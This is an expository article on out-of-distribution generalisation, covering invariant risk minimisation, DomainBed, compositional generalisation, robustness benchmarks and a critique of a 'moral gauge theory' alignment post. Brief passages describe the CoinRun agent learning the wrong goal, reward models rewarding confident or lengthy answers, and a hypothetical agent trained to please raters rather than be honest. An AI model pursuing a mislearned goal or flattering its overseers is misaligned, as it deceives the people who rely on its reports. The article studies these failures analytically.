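$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi) \le R^e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e.$$

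Here $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. Checking the condition in any one environment means finding the best classifier there, which makes the whole problem hard to solve, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2.$$

In this version, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. The penalty measures whether multiplying the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss in any one environment. If it would, the predictions aren't optimal there, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that is penalized.

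Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network has to say whether a digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone allows at most 75% accuracy. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
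|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This is an impressive result, since nobody specified that the method should ignore colour. But the researchers chose the environments so that one simple feature varied between them, and they had no guarantee for nonlinear models like the one they trained.

### How many environments it takes

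*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM can fail even with unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. The paper assumes that each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. For linear models, it proves that IRM finds the right predictor if $E > d_e$. If $E \le d_e$, IRM generally prefers a predictor that uses environmental features, because that predictor also satisfies the constraints and has a lower error.

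For example, suppose a photo's background has two features, greenness and brightness, with equal and independent noise. For cows, they average 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, they average the negatives of those values. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both countries, so the same rule for classifying by the sum is optimal in both, and IRM accepts it. If a third country had averages of 2 and 2 for cows, the sum would average 4 there. This would show that the sum is unstable and leave no other combination to exploit. With a hundred background features, ruling out every such combination would take 101 countries.

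For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, this predictor can differ from the ideal one on fewer than one training input in a trillion, yet it gets almost everything wrong in an environment where the environmental correlations are reversed. The IRM objective was supposed to rule out such predictors, but the proof shows that it hardly penalises this one. The proof does not show that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the results to several of IRM's successors.

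### Ordinary training catches up

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the best-known experimental check, introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods that learn from several domains and are then tested on a new one. For example, a network might train on photos, paintings and sketches and then classify cartoons. The first version compared nine methods on seven image collections and trained 45,900 networks. One of the nine was *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is ordinary training on all the data pooled together.

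With the settings of every method chosen on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on new domains and IRM 66.0%. The best method reached 67.2%. ERM also beat the published results of earlier specialised methods, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute to larger networks, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. (Lopez-Paz and Gulrajani are both co-authors of the IRM paper, so this was hardly a hostile test.)

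On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using the training environments. When they used labelled data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Each score is an average over runs in which each environment in turn served as the test. So IRM could find the invariant solution, but the training environments weren't enough to identify the settings that would find it. A designer who doesn't know the deployment conditions has no labelled data from them to choose settings with.

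DomainBed doesn't prove that invariance is useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether some of its tasks are possible, since it's unclear why a network that has seen only photos should recognise cartoons. They also point out that each method assumes its own kind of invariance and that none of these assumptions can be tested in advance.

### When can a spurious correlation be removed?

That work is no longer recent, but its basic finding has lasted. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ERM as hard to beat and says researchers saw similar patterns on WILDS, another benchmark of distribution shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed result as its reason for a parallel study on data that combines several types of input.

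Very large models are harder to test on unfamiliar inputs, because they may already have been trained on the "new" domain. A model trained on millions of cartoons, for example, doesn't have to generalise from photos to cartoons. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that foundation models' apparent success on these tasks often comes from contaminated training data.

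Large models still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from real mistakes GPT-4o made on questions about images. The best of 15 vision-language models answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the benchmark is built from one model's errors, this result overstates how often models fail on ordinary questions, and it applies to the models of mid-2025. More usefully, fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently by training models to use the whole image.

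Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask when removal is possible at all. Their statistical theory covers linear models with Gaussian data. The central quantity is a measure of diversity, $\gamma$, which is large when the environments differ a lot in how the spurious features relate to the label. If the environments don't differ in this respect, no amount of data can separate the stable features from the spurious ones. If they do, and if they differ in enough directions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

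$$\frac{k\,(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of stable dimensions and $|\mathcal E|$ the number of environments. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same. But to cover every direction by this route takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, which matches the count in Rosenfeld's theorem.

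Even when there is enough data to identify the stable feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can if a related problem is computationally hard. They don't prove that the related problem is hard, and their result concerns worst cases. It does suggest that when IRM fails on a given dataset, the cause may be the computational difficulty of the task rather than a flaw in IRM.

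IRM did better in their experiments than it did in DomainBed. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst. Waterbirds is a version of the cow problem that uses real images, and the background usually matches the type of bird.

| Dataset | Ordinary, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | Ordinary, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
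| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

In both cases, improving the data for ordinary training helped more than switching to IRM. This is unsurprising for Waterbirds, where "high diversity" means that the researchers reduced the spurious correlation itself. IRM also beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST at zero diversity, where it has no differences between environments to compare, so some of its advantage probably comes from something other than comparing environments.

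Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, presents a theorem that any algorithm with guarantees on unfamiliar data must encode causal structure. The theorem assumes that a causal model generates the data and that every feature is either spurious or causal. In the proof, a feature with an unchanging relation to the answer is "invariant and hence causal". That step doesn't hold in general. If a disease is equally common everywhere and produces the same rash everywhere, the rash predicts the disease equally well everywhere without causing it. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that a guarantee needs some relation that stays fixed.

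### Recombining known parts

Another hope is that a system can handle a new situation because it has learned all the parts. Arjovsky and colleagues note in passing that compositional assumptions often let a model learn in one part of the input space and work in another.

In simple cases this is provable. Suppose the force a robot needs to lift a load is the weight of its gripper plus the weight of the box. It needs 30 newtons with gripper A and box 1, 34 with gripper B and box 1, and 50 with gripper A and box 2. It has never used gripper B with box 2, but the force has to be $34 + 50 - 30 = 54$, because

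$$u(B) + v(2) = [u(B)+v(1)] + [u(A)+v(2)] - [u(A)+v(1)].$$

If a task has five slots with ten options each, 46 well-chosen examples are enough to determine all 100,000 combinations.

The proof requires the parts to combine by the rule that the model assumes, here addition. If gripper B can't grip box 2 firmly, the rule is wrong for that pair, and the model will still predict 54 without any warning. Every part must also occur in training, and the training combinations must overlap. If the robot had used only A with 1 and B with 2, the data would not determine the force for B with 1. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result of this kind, with conditions on the model's form and on which combinations the training data cover.

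Ordinary neural networks don't necessarily learn the rules for combining words. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 artificial commands, such as "jump twice and walk left", that a network must translate into sequences of actions. When the commands were split randomly between training and test sets, recurrent networks got more than 99% of the test commands right. In another experiment, the training set included "jump" only on its own, but used other verbs in many combinations. Accuracy then fell to about 1% on new commands that combined "jump" with familiar words, such as "jump twice".

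SCAN is no longer a serious obstacle. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports at least 99% accuracy on every split, using an OpenAI code model and 14 worked examples. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 16%. Much of the compositional structure therefore came from the prompt, which showed the model how to break a command into pieces. The model was also trained on a great deal of code, so its training data was nothing like that of the original test, where "jump" appeared only in isolation.

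Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that ordinary networks with no special architecture learn to recombine parts if the model and training set are large enough and the training data covers the space of tasks well enough. They also linked image generators' failures to combine known concepts to how clearly those concepts could be read from the model's internal state. Scale can thus replace a built-in rule for composition, but the training data must still cover the tasks well. The results from Voigt and colleagues' small transformers are consistent with this, since the models handled unfamiliar behaviour but did worse when a program needed an unfamiliar structure.

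### Moral gauge theory

*Moral gauge theory*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea of invariance to AI alignment. Its author labels it speculative and says they wrote it mostly to clarify their own thoughts. The post starts from the problem that language models are often trained with a reward function learned from human ratings, which may work on familiar text but fail on unfamiliar text.

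*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models for combined images and text had learned shortcuts that used only the text. These shortcuts worked on familiar data but failed on other data. Fokoué similarly describes reward models that favour long answers, bullet points and a confident tone.

The post's solution comes from physics. A system has a *gauge symmetry* if we can change its description, even differently at each point, without changing anything observable. The post treats moral frameworks as different coordinate systems for judging the same text. A "gauge field" would translate between them, and the reward would depend only on quantities that all frameworks agree on. The *weak claim* is that such invariance helps an AI generalise beyond its training data. The *strong claim* is that this generalisation is impossible without it.

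Both of the post's claims are based on two examples. One is IRM, but the argument relies on the thought experiment about cows and camels and leaves out IRM's later results. In DomainBed, ordinary training performed as well as the methods that enforce invariance. This is evidence against the strong claim and gives the weak one little support.

The other example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It represents numbers as angles and adds the angles, and it generalises because this is the right operation for clock arithmetic. The post observes that rotating the representation leaves the output unchanged, but this doesn't explain the generalisation. If we turn every input angle by 10° and every answer's position by 20°, the sums still come out right, but that is only a relabelling. A network that had memorised its training sums would also allow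 relabellings, as long as we adjusted its later layers to match. The standard experiment also holds out random pairs of numbers from a single addition table, so it tests generalisation within the training distribution.

The author answers five objections:

- **Is this a universal moral theory?** No. The post doesn't even specify the symmetry.
- **What if moral frameworks are too different to translate?** Then the reward has no suitable invariant, won't generalise and should be thrown out.
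- **How would we know which symmetries are correct?** We wouldn't, because morality gives no measurable feedback. But phrases with similar meanings should probably get similar evaluations.
- **How would anyone implement it?** The author isn't sure, and suggests a penalty like the one in IRM.
- **What about Goodhart's law**, by which a proxy stops tracking the real goal once a system optimises it? The author hopes that proxies will turn out less invariant than true rewards, and admits to not having thought it through.

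These replies are candid, but the second is circular. Its grounds for rejecting any reward without an invariant are that such a reward can't generalise, which is the strong claim the post was meant to show.

The post takes electromagnetism as its model, where the symmetry rotates the phase of a field without changing the field's squared size. This also creates a problem that the post doesn't address. If +1 means strong approval and −1 means strong condemnation, a half turn changes one into the other, but the squared size is 1 in both cases. A reward built on the squared size would reflect how strongly people feel about an act, but not whether they are for or against it. A different symmetry might avoid this problem, but someone would still have to find one.

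Several premises are untested. Nobody has shown that rival moral frameworks agree on any useful quantity, or that a reward with the right invariance would rank new cases correctly. The post also gives no experiment to support its prediction that an AI would learn a conservation law more readily than a patchwork of human ratings. The suggestion about similar phrases is the easiest to test. A researcher could penalise a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently and see whether it then does better on kinds of moral question that were missing from its training data.

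Even if that succeeded, a system trained on the reward could learn a different goal. In CoinRun, the reward was correct in every level, but the agent still learned to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

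## How claims of graceful degradation are usually assessed

Researchers usually assess these claims with benchmarks. They train several models, score them on data that differ from the training data in a planned way, and compare the scores. The conclusion can depend on how they choose the unfamiliar data and what they compare the scores with.

### Graded corruptions

The easiest way to get unfamiliar data is to damage familiar data. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 19 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, to ordinary ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Let $E_{s,c}(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The *corruption error* compares the model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

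$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

The main score is the average over 15 of the corruptions. A *relative* version subtracts each network's error on clean photographs from every term, so it measures only the increase in error caused by the corruptions.

The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose AlexNet errs on 40% of clean images and on 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% at the five severities, while a newer network errs on 20% of clean images and then on 35, 50, 65, 80 and 90%. The newer network makes fewer errors at every severity, and its corruption error is 0.81. Its relative corruption error is 1.13, because its error rate starts lower on clean images and rises more on average under corruption.

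Neither version of the score can show whether errors rise suddenly or gradually as corruption gets more severe. A network with errors of 20, 20, 20, 80 and 90% at the five severity levels gets the same corruption error as one with errors of 30, 38, 46, 54 and 62%, since both lists add up to 230. ImageNet-C contains the data for a degradation curve, but the curve can't be recovered from the headline score alone.

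Some newer tests do publish the whole curve. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested models that make predictions from tables of data, and altered a growing share of the input columns. These are average accuracies on yes/no tasks:

| Share of columns altered | CatBoost (decision trees) | ModernNCA (neural network) | MLP (plain neural network) |
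|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 80.5% |
| 20% | 83.4% | 70.8% | 78.1% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 59.8% | 74.3% |
| 60% | 71.4% | 56.8% | 69.8% |
| 80% | 63.1% | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| 100% | 53.7% | 51.2% | 53.4% |

CatBoost and ModernNCA tie on familiar data, but ModernNCA drops 16 points at the first step and CatBoost drops 3.5, which is good evidence that they differ in robustness. The plain network drops the least at every step, but CatBoost is more accurate throughout.

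### Natural shifts

Artificial corruptions are easy to grade but may not resemble what happens in use. WILDS, a collection of tasks published in 2021, uses differences between training and test data that arose in the real world. In one task, a model learns to identify animals in photographs from some camera traps and is tested on photographs from others. In another, it learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from a different one. Other tasks use satellite images from new regions and later years, and online comments about different groups of people.

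These shifts are more realistic, but researchers can't vary their size in controlled steps. Two hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and staining methods at once, so a test at a second hospital gives one point on a degradation curve, at an unknown distance from the start. Success there doesn't show whether performance would drop sharply under a slightly larger shift.

ImageNet-C and WILDS are several years old, and recent studies mostly use them within larger comparisons. Some newer benchmarks use shifts designed for one application, such as self-driving in *ControlledShifts*.

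### Leaving out whole sources

Researchers with data from many sources can train on all but one and test on the one they left out. DomainBed did this with styles of picture and the materials study did it with chemical elements. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this choice of split matters for classifiers that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The data came from 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1 8B, and only the split changed:

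| Test data | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the pooled data, rotated five times (cross-validation) | 0.996 |
| Separate test sets from sources that also supplied training data | 0.997 |
| An entire dataset missing from training, for each dataset in turn | 0.912 |

At an AUC of 0.996, a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one in 0.4% of random pairs, compared with 8.8% at an AUC of 0.912, a 22-fold increase. The higher error rate didn't show up on the separate test sets because they came from the same six sources as part of the training data.

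The easier splits are lenient partly because most of the benchmark's datasets contain only one class. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A classifier can get most answers right by recognising the source, perhaps from the layout of an email, without learning anything about attacks. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. But single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap. On five datasets that contain both classes, leaving the tested dataset out of training still lowered the weighted average score by 12.5 points.

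The area under the curve can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin got the 0.912 figure by pooling predictions from classifiers that were each trained without a different dataset. These classifiers may score on different scales, which alone can lower the pooled figure. The accuracy gaps for individual datasets avoid this problem. They ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points among the six datasets with official test sets, so the average gap is a poor guide to the gap on the next new source.

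### Changing an agent's environment

Testers of an agent that learns from reward can change the environment itself. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* covers both the environment and the system that turns the agent's policy into actions. That system can change when, for example, engineers round a network's numbers to fit it on a cheaper chip.

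The framework's authors reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for agents that act on camera images. Two methods for controlling a simulated robot hand had these success rates:

| Condition | SGQN | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|
| Training (approximate, read from graphs) | 89% | 86% |
| Colours changed, hard version | 32% | 60% |
| Camera moved, hard version | 51% | 16% |

Testers would recommend PIE-G if they changed only the colours, but SGQN if they moved only the camera. A third method, VRL3, had a 0% success rate in both the easy and the hard colour tests, so its curve between them was flat.

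Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, adds noise at different points in the loop between agent and environment. In tests with a simulated running robot, noise in the observations reduced one agent's reward by 84%, while noise with the same standard deviation in its actions reduced it by 34%. This shows that "robust to noise" is too vague a claim. It doesn't prove that observations are the weaker point, because noise with the same standard deviation needn't be an equally severe disturbance in both places. The paper also classifies eleven published robustness experiments by what they changed. None of them changed how the agent observes its environment or how its policy is carried out.

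### Accuracy on the line

Across many benchmarks, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on unfamiliar data. The pattern takes its name from *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper that reports it for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and camera-trap photographs. The points form a roughly straight line after each accuracy $a$ is replaced by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

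$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{OOD}}) \approx k\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}}) + b.$$

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve.

One explanation is that different models tend to fail on the same examples. Suppose familiar data are 70% easy, 20% medium and 10% hard, and the new data are 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard. A weak model that gets only the easy examples right scores 70% on the familiar data and 40% on the new data. A better model that also gets the medium examples right scores 90% and 70%. The ranking can't change as long as better models are right wherever weaker ones are and the new data contain the same kinds of example in different proportions. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports part of this account, attributing much of the accuracy drop on unfamiliar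 images to a larger share of images that are hard for the network to classify.

Because of this trend, a structure that merely makes a model better at its familiar task will also appear to make it degrade more gracefully. On a line with $k=1$ and $b=-1$, an ordinary network with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets 61% on the new data, a loss of 29 points, while one with 95% gets 74%, a loss of 21. The loss shrinks although neither network has any special robustness.

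*Effective robustness*, which Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this. It is the model's accuracy on unfamiliar data minus the accuracy that the trend predicts for an ordinary model with the same familiar accuracy. The following systems are invented:

| System | Familiar accuracy | Unfamiliar accuracy | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
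| Ordinary network | 90% | 61% | 61% | 0 |
| Structured system P | 95% | 76% | 74% | +2 |
| Structured system Q | 90% | 70% | 61% | +9 |

P beats the ordinary network by 15 points on unfamiliar data, but any model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would have gained 13 of those points. Q provides much better evidence that its structure helps on unfamiliar data, because it gets examples right that ordinary networks with the same accuracy on familiar data get wrong. A buyer should still prefer P, which is more accurate on both kinds of data. Effective robustness depends on which models define the trend, and it doesn't identify a cause. A system can score above the trend because its developers trained it on more varied data.

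The trend doesn't hold when a feature helps on familiar data but misleads on the new data, as colour did on Colored MNIST. It also didn't hold in the materials study when the left-out element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen.

### Groups for which better models do worse

A strong overall trend can also conceal large groups of examples where the trend runs the other way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such groups. It has four steps:

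1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same familiar data and measure their accuracy there.
2. Record which unfamiliar examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a set of examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with familiar accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

They counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal of the trend. The table gives the largest set they found for each benchmark, with their rounded percentages.

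| Unfamiliar test data | Size | Largest set with a reversed trend | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (75%) | 1,800 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 (50%) | 710 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 (Camelyon) | 146,722 | 60,000 (40%) | 944 |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 4,200 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 (Camelyon) | 129,838 | 35,000 (25%) | 944 |
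| Wildlife at a new camera (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 2,980 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 2,804 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all patients and −0.60 in the selected set. An invented example shows how both can be true. Three quarters of patients belong to one group. Model A is right for 72% of that group and 96% of the remaining patients, while model B is right for 74% and 58%. Model A is more accurate overall, at 78% to 70%, but model B is more accurate for the larger group.

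Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, states the result more strongly in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages match the table, but the table reports correlations across many models. With a correlation of −0.3, the best model on familiar data might well rank in the middle on the selected set.

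Chance is unlikely to fully explain the negative correlation, although a search through thousands of examples might be expected to find one by chance. The reversal also held for models outside the search, though it was weaker when the search and the check used different families of architecture. Random sets kept the positive trend, and the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the method wasn't just collecting hard or mislabelled cases. In the X-ray set, the share of healthy patients was almost unchanged, at 39% against 38%, while an uncommon category of lung-lining conditions was overrepresented. The selected wildlife photographs included partly hidden animals and infrared shots.

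It is less certain that spurious correlations cause every reversal, because most of the datasets lack labels that would identify the misleading feature. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the overall trend "is often" an artifact of mixing different examples, but the published abstract changes this to "can be", which fits the evidence better.

When vision-language models were tested without further training, the trend stayed positive even on the selected sets. This doesn't show that newer models are immune, because these public datasets may have been in their training data, in which case nothing in the test was unfamiliar. If the datasets were new to the models, both halves of the comparison were unfamiliar.

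### Changed inputs and changed answers

When accuracy falls at a new site, the cause matters for any claim about structure. A structure that helps with unusual patients can't be expected to help when the correct answers change. In 2023, Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky proposed a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) that splits the drop in accuracy by cause.

The method compares the two sites on inputs that both of them have. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of inputs at the old and new sites, the shared distribution $S$ has a density proportional to

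$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large only where both are. Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the model's error rates on input $x$ at the old and new sites. Then

$$\mathbb E_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb E_P[r_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb E_S[r_P]-\mathbb E_P[r_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_S[r_Q]-\mathbb E_S[r_P]}_{\text{changed answers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb E_S[r_Q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}.$$

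Here is a triage example with invented numbers.

| Patients | Share at old hospital | Share at new hospital | Share in $S$ | Error at old hospital | Error at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 80 | 80% | 40% | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| Adults over 80 | 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% | 32% |
| Children | 0% | 20% | 0% | none seen | 40% |

The overall error rises from 8% to 22.8%. Applying the old error rates to the shared mixture gives 10%, so 2 points come from a larger share of hard familiar patients. Switching to the new hospital's error rates gives 14%, so 4 points come from changed answers. The remaining 8.8 points come from patients who are rare or absent in the old data, and this is the part that a structure that extrapolates correctly would reduce.

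In practice nobody knows the densities, so the analyst trains a classifier to tell the two sites' records apart and uses its probabilities to reweight them. The method requires correct answers from the new site, so it is used for diagnosis after a test. The sites must also have some inputs in common, or $S$ doesn't exist. If the new hospital's patients differ in something that neither hospital records, the difference will look like a change in the answers.

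Comparing results between datasets is a cruder way to answer the same question. Cheng and colleagues tested XGBoost, a decision-tree method, against TabPFN v2, a transformer trained on synthetic tables generated by causal models. XGBoost was more accurate under both concept shift and covariate shift, and its lead was smaller under covariate shift. So, as the theory would predict, the causal structure in its training examples didn't protect TabPFN v2 from concept shift. But the two kinds of shift came from different datasets, some of which may simply be harder.

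### Predicting accuracy without new labels

Labelling data from a new site is expensive, so some researchers try to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled inputs. One method sets a confidence threshold using familiar data, then predicts accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the model's confidence is above that threshold. Another bases its estimate on how often separately trained models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 unfamiliar datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched their ranking by actual accuracy, and counted a method as effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7.

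| Test data | Kind of shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | artificial corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| iWildCam | camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of sick women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

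The methods did well on the artificial corruptions that earlier studies had mostly used, and much worse on many natural shifts. For some groups of people, several methods ranked the models in nearly reverse order. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes this. In one dataset of faces, most blond people are women, and models tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence will then predict high accuracy where accuracy is low. The failure disappeared when the team tested each object category in PACS separately, where no such correlation separates the groups.

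The count of effective methods is slightly strict. One method's scores ran in the opposite direction from the one expected on most datasets, and reversing their sign would have made the method effective on five of them. But neither sign would work on every dataset, and a user without labels couldn't tell when to reverse it.

Even a perfect rank correlation would only help a hospital choose a model. The hospital still wouldn't know whether the best model is right 90% or 60% of the time, so the correlation can't serve as the timely warning that graceful degradation may require. The two-worlds argument also limits all these methods, because two sites can have identical inputs but different correct answers.

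### Impact and recovery in agents

An agent may keep learning after its environment changes, so a single score can mix how much the change hurt its performance with how well it recovered. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* measures the two separately, with performance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The *immediate impact* is the change from the last measurement before the shift to the first one after it, before the agent can learn from the new conditions. The paper measures later performance by its average over a fixed period, its lowest point and its final level. It measures recovery by the time the agent takes to reach a chosen target and by its gain from the lowest point to the end.

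A single *shift adaptation score* combines everything except the immediate impact. Let $B$ and $A$ be average performance before and after the shift, $E$ the final level, $G$ the gain from the lowest point, $T$ the recovery time and $H$ the length of the period. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sqrt{Z\,E}}{1+\frac{T}{H}(1-G)(1-E)}, \qquad Z = A + \frac{1-A}{2-A}\,(B-A).$$

The authors tried it on a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They made one change after 250 of 400 episodes, and the agents went on learning. Two of the agents used the standard learning algorithms DQN and PPO. These are average success rates over five runs:

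| Agent and change | Before | After | Lowest | Final | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, obstacles start to move | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| DQN, view displaced by one cell | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| PPO, obstacles start to move | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| PPO, view displaced by one cell | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

DQN coped better with moving obstacles and PPO with the displaced view, though results varied widely between runs. PPO's average even rose after its view changed, because it was still improving at its task, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed the harm. The harm was visible in a comparison with agents trained without any change, which did better than every shifted version over the whole experiment.

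If two agents perform equally well after a shift and recover alike, the combined score is higher for the one that lost more performance. For example, suppose both average 0.5 after the shift, but one averaged 0.95 before it and the other averaged 0.5. The first gets $Z = 0.65$ and the second gets 0.5. The shared recovery target of 0.90 was also higher than PPO's performance before the shift. The separate measures are therefore more useful than the combined score.

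For a claim about built-in structure, the immediate impact matters most, but the experiment could hardly measure it. Each success rate was a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode could change it by at most 0.02. When DQN began from an unfamiliar side of the grid, its average immediate impact was −0.020, the largest possible fall, so it must have failed its first episode in all five runs. Five episodes are too few to tell how far its chance of success had fallen.

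## What evidence would establish a claim

When designers say that a structure keeps decisions sound on unfamiliar inputs, their claim goes beyond their data. People disagree about who must supply the missing evidence and how much.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a rule for judging plans to make advanced AI safe. He observes that many of them contain a step in which good behaviour somehow carries over from situations people have checked to situations they haven't. He calls this out-of-distribution step "magic". He thinks a good plan avoids such a step, makes a strong case that it needs less magic than competing plans, or tests the step and tries to understand it deeply.

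When people train a model from human ratings, they can reward it for answers they are able to verify, but they rely on it behaving equally well where they can't. The same problem arises when developers train one network to explain what another network's internal activity means. They can only train the explainer on questions whose answers they can check by other means, but they need it for the questions they can't check that way.

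Critics reply that generalisation should be measured, but that anyone who rejected every unexplained out-of-distribution step in advance would also have predicted that neural networks don't work. "Train on enough good examples" also sounds implausible, yet it worked for predicting the next word. Forecasts of rapid AI progress often include such steps too, so sceptics of alignment plans may be rejecting them selectively.

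The reply is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against Gao's actual rule, which accepts a step that somebody has tested. Next-word prediction passed that kind of test, which was possible because the next word is always available for checking. Gao worries mostly about steps where nobody has the right answers for the new cases.

Claims about an agent's goals arguably also need stronger evidence than claims about its skills. If an agent misremembers a formula, its bridge design fails a simulation, which gives it a reason to look for the mistake. If training has taught it to please its raters rather than be honest with them, no simulation fails, and the agent may have no reason to change. In new situations, an agent is therefore more likely to correct mistakes in its skills than mistakes in its goals. This seems right as a tendency, though many skill errors also go unnoticed, as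 the small errors in the hospital's admission forecasts would have.

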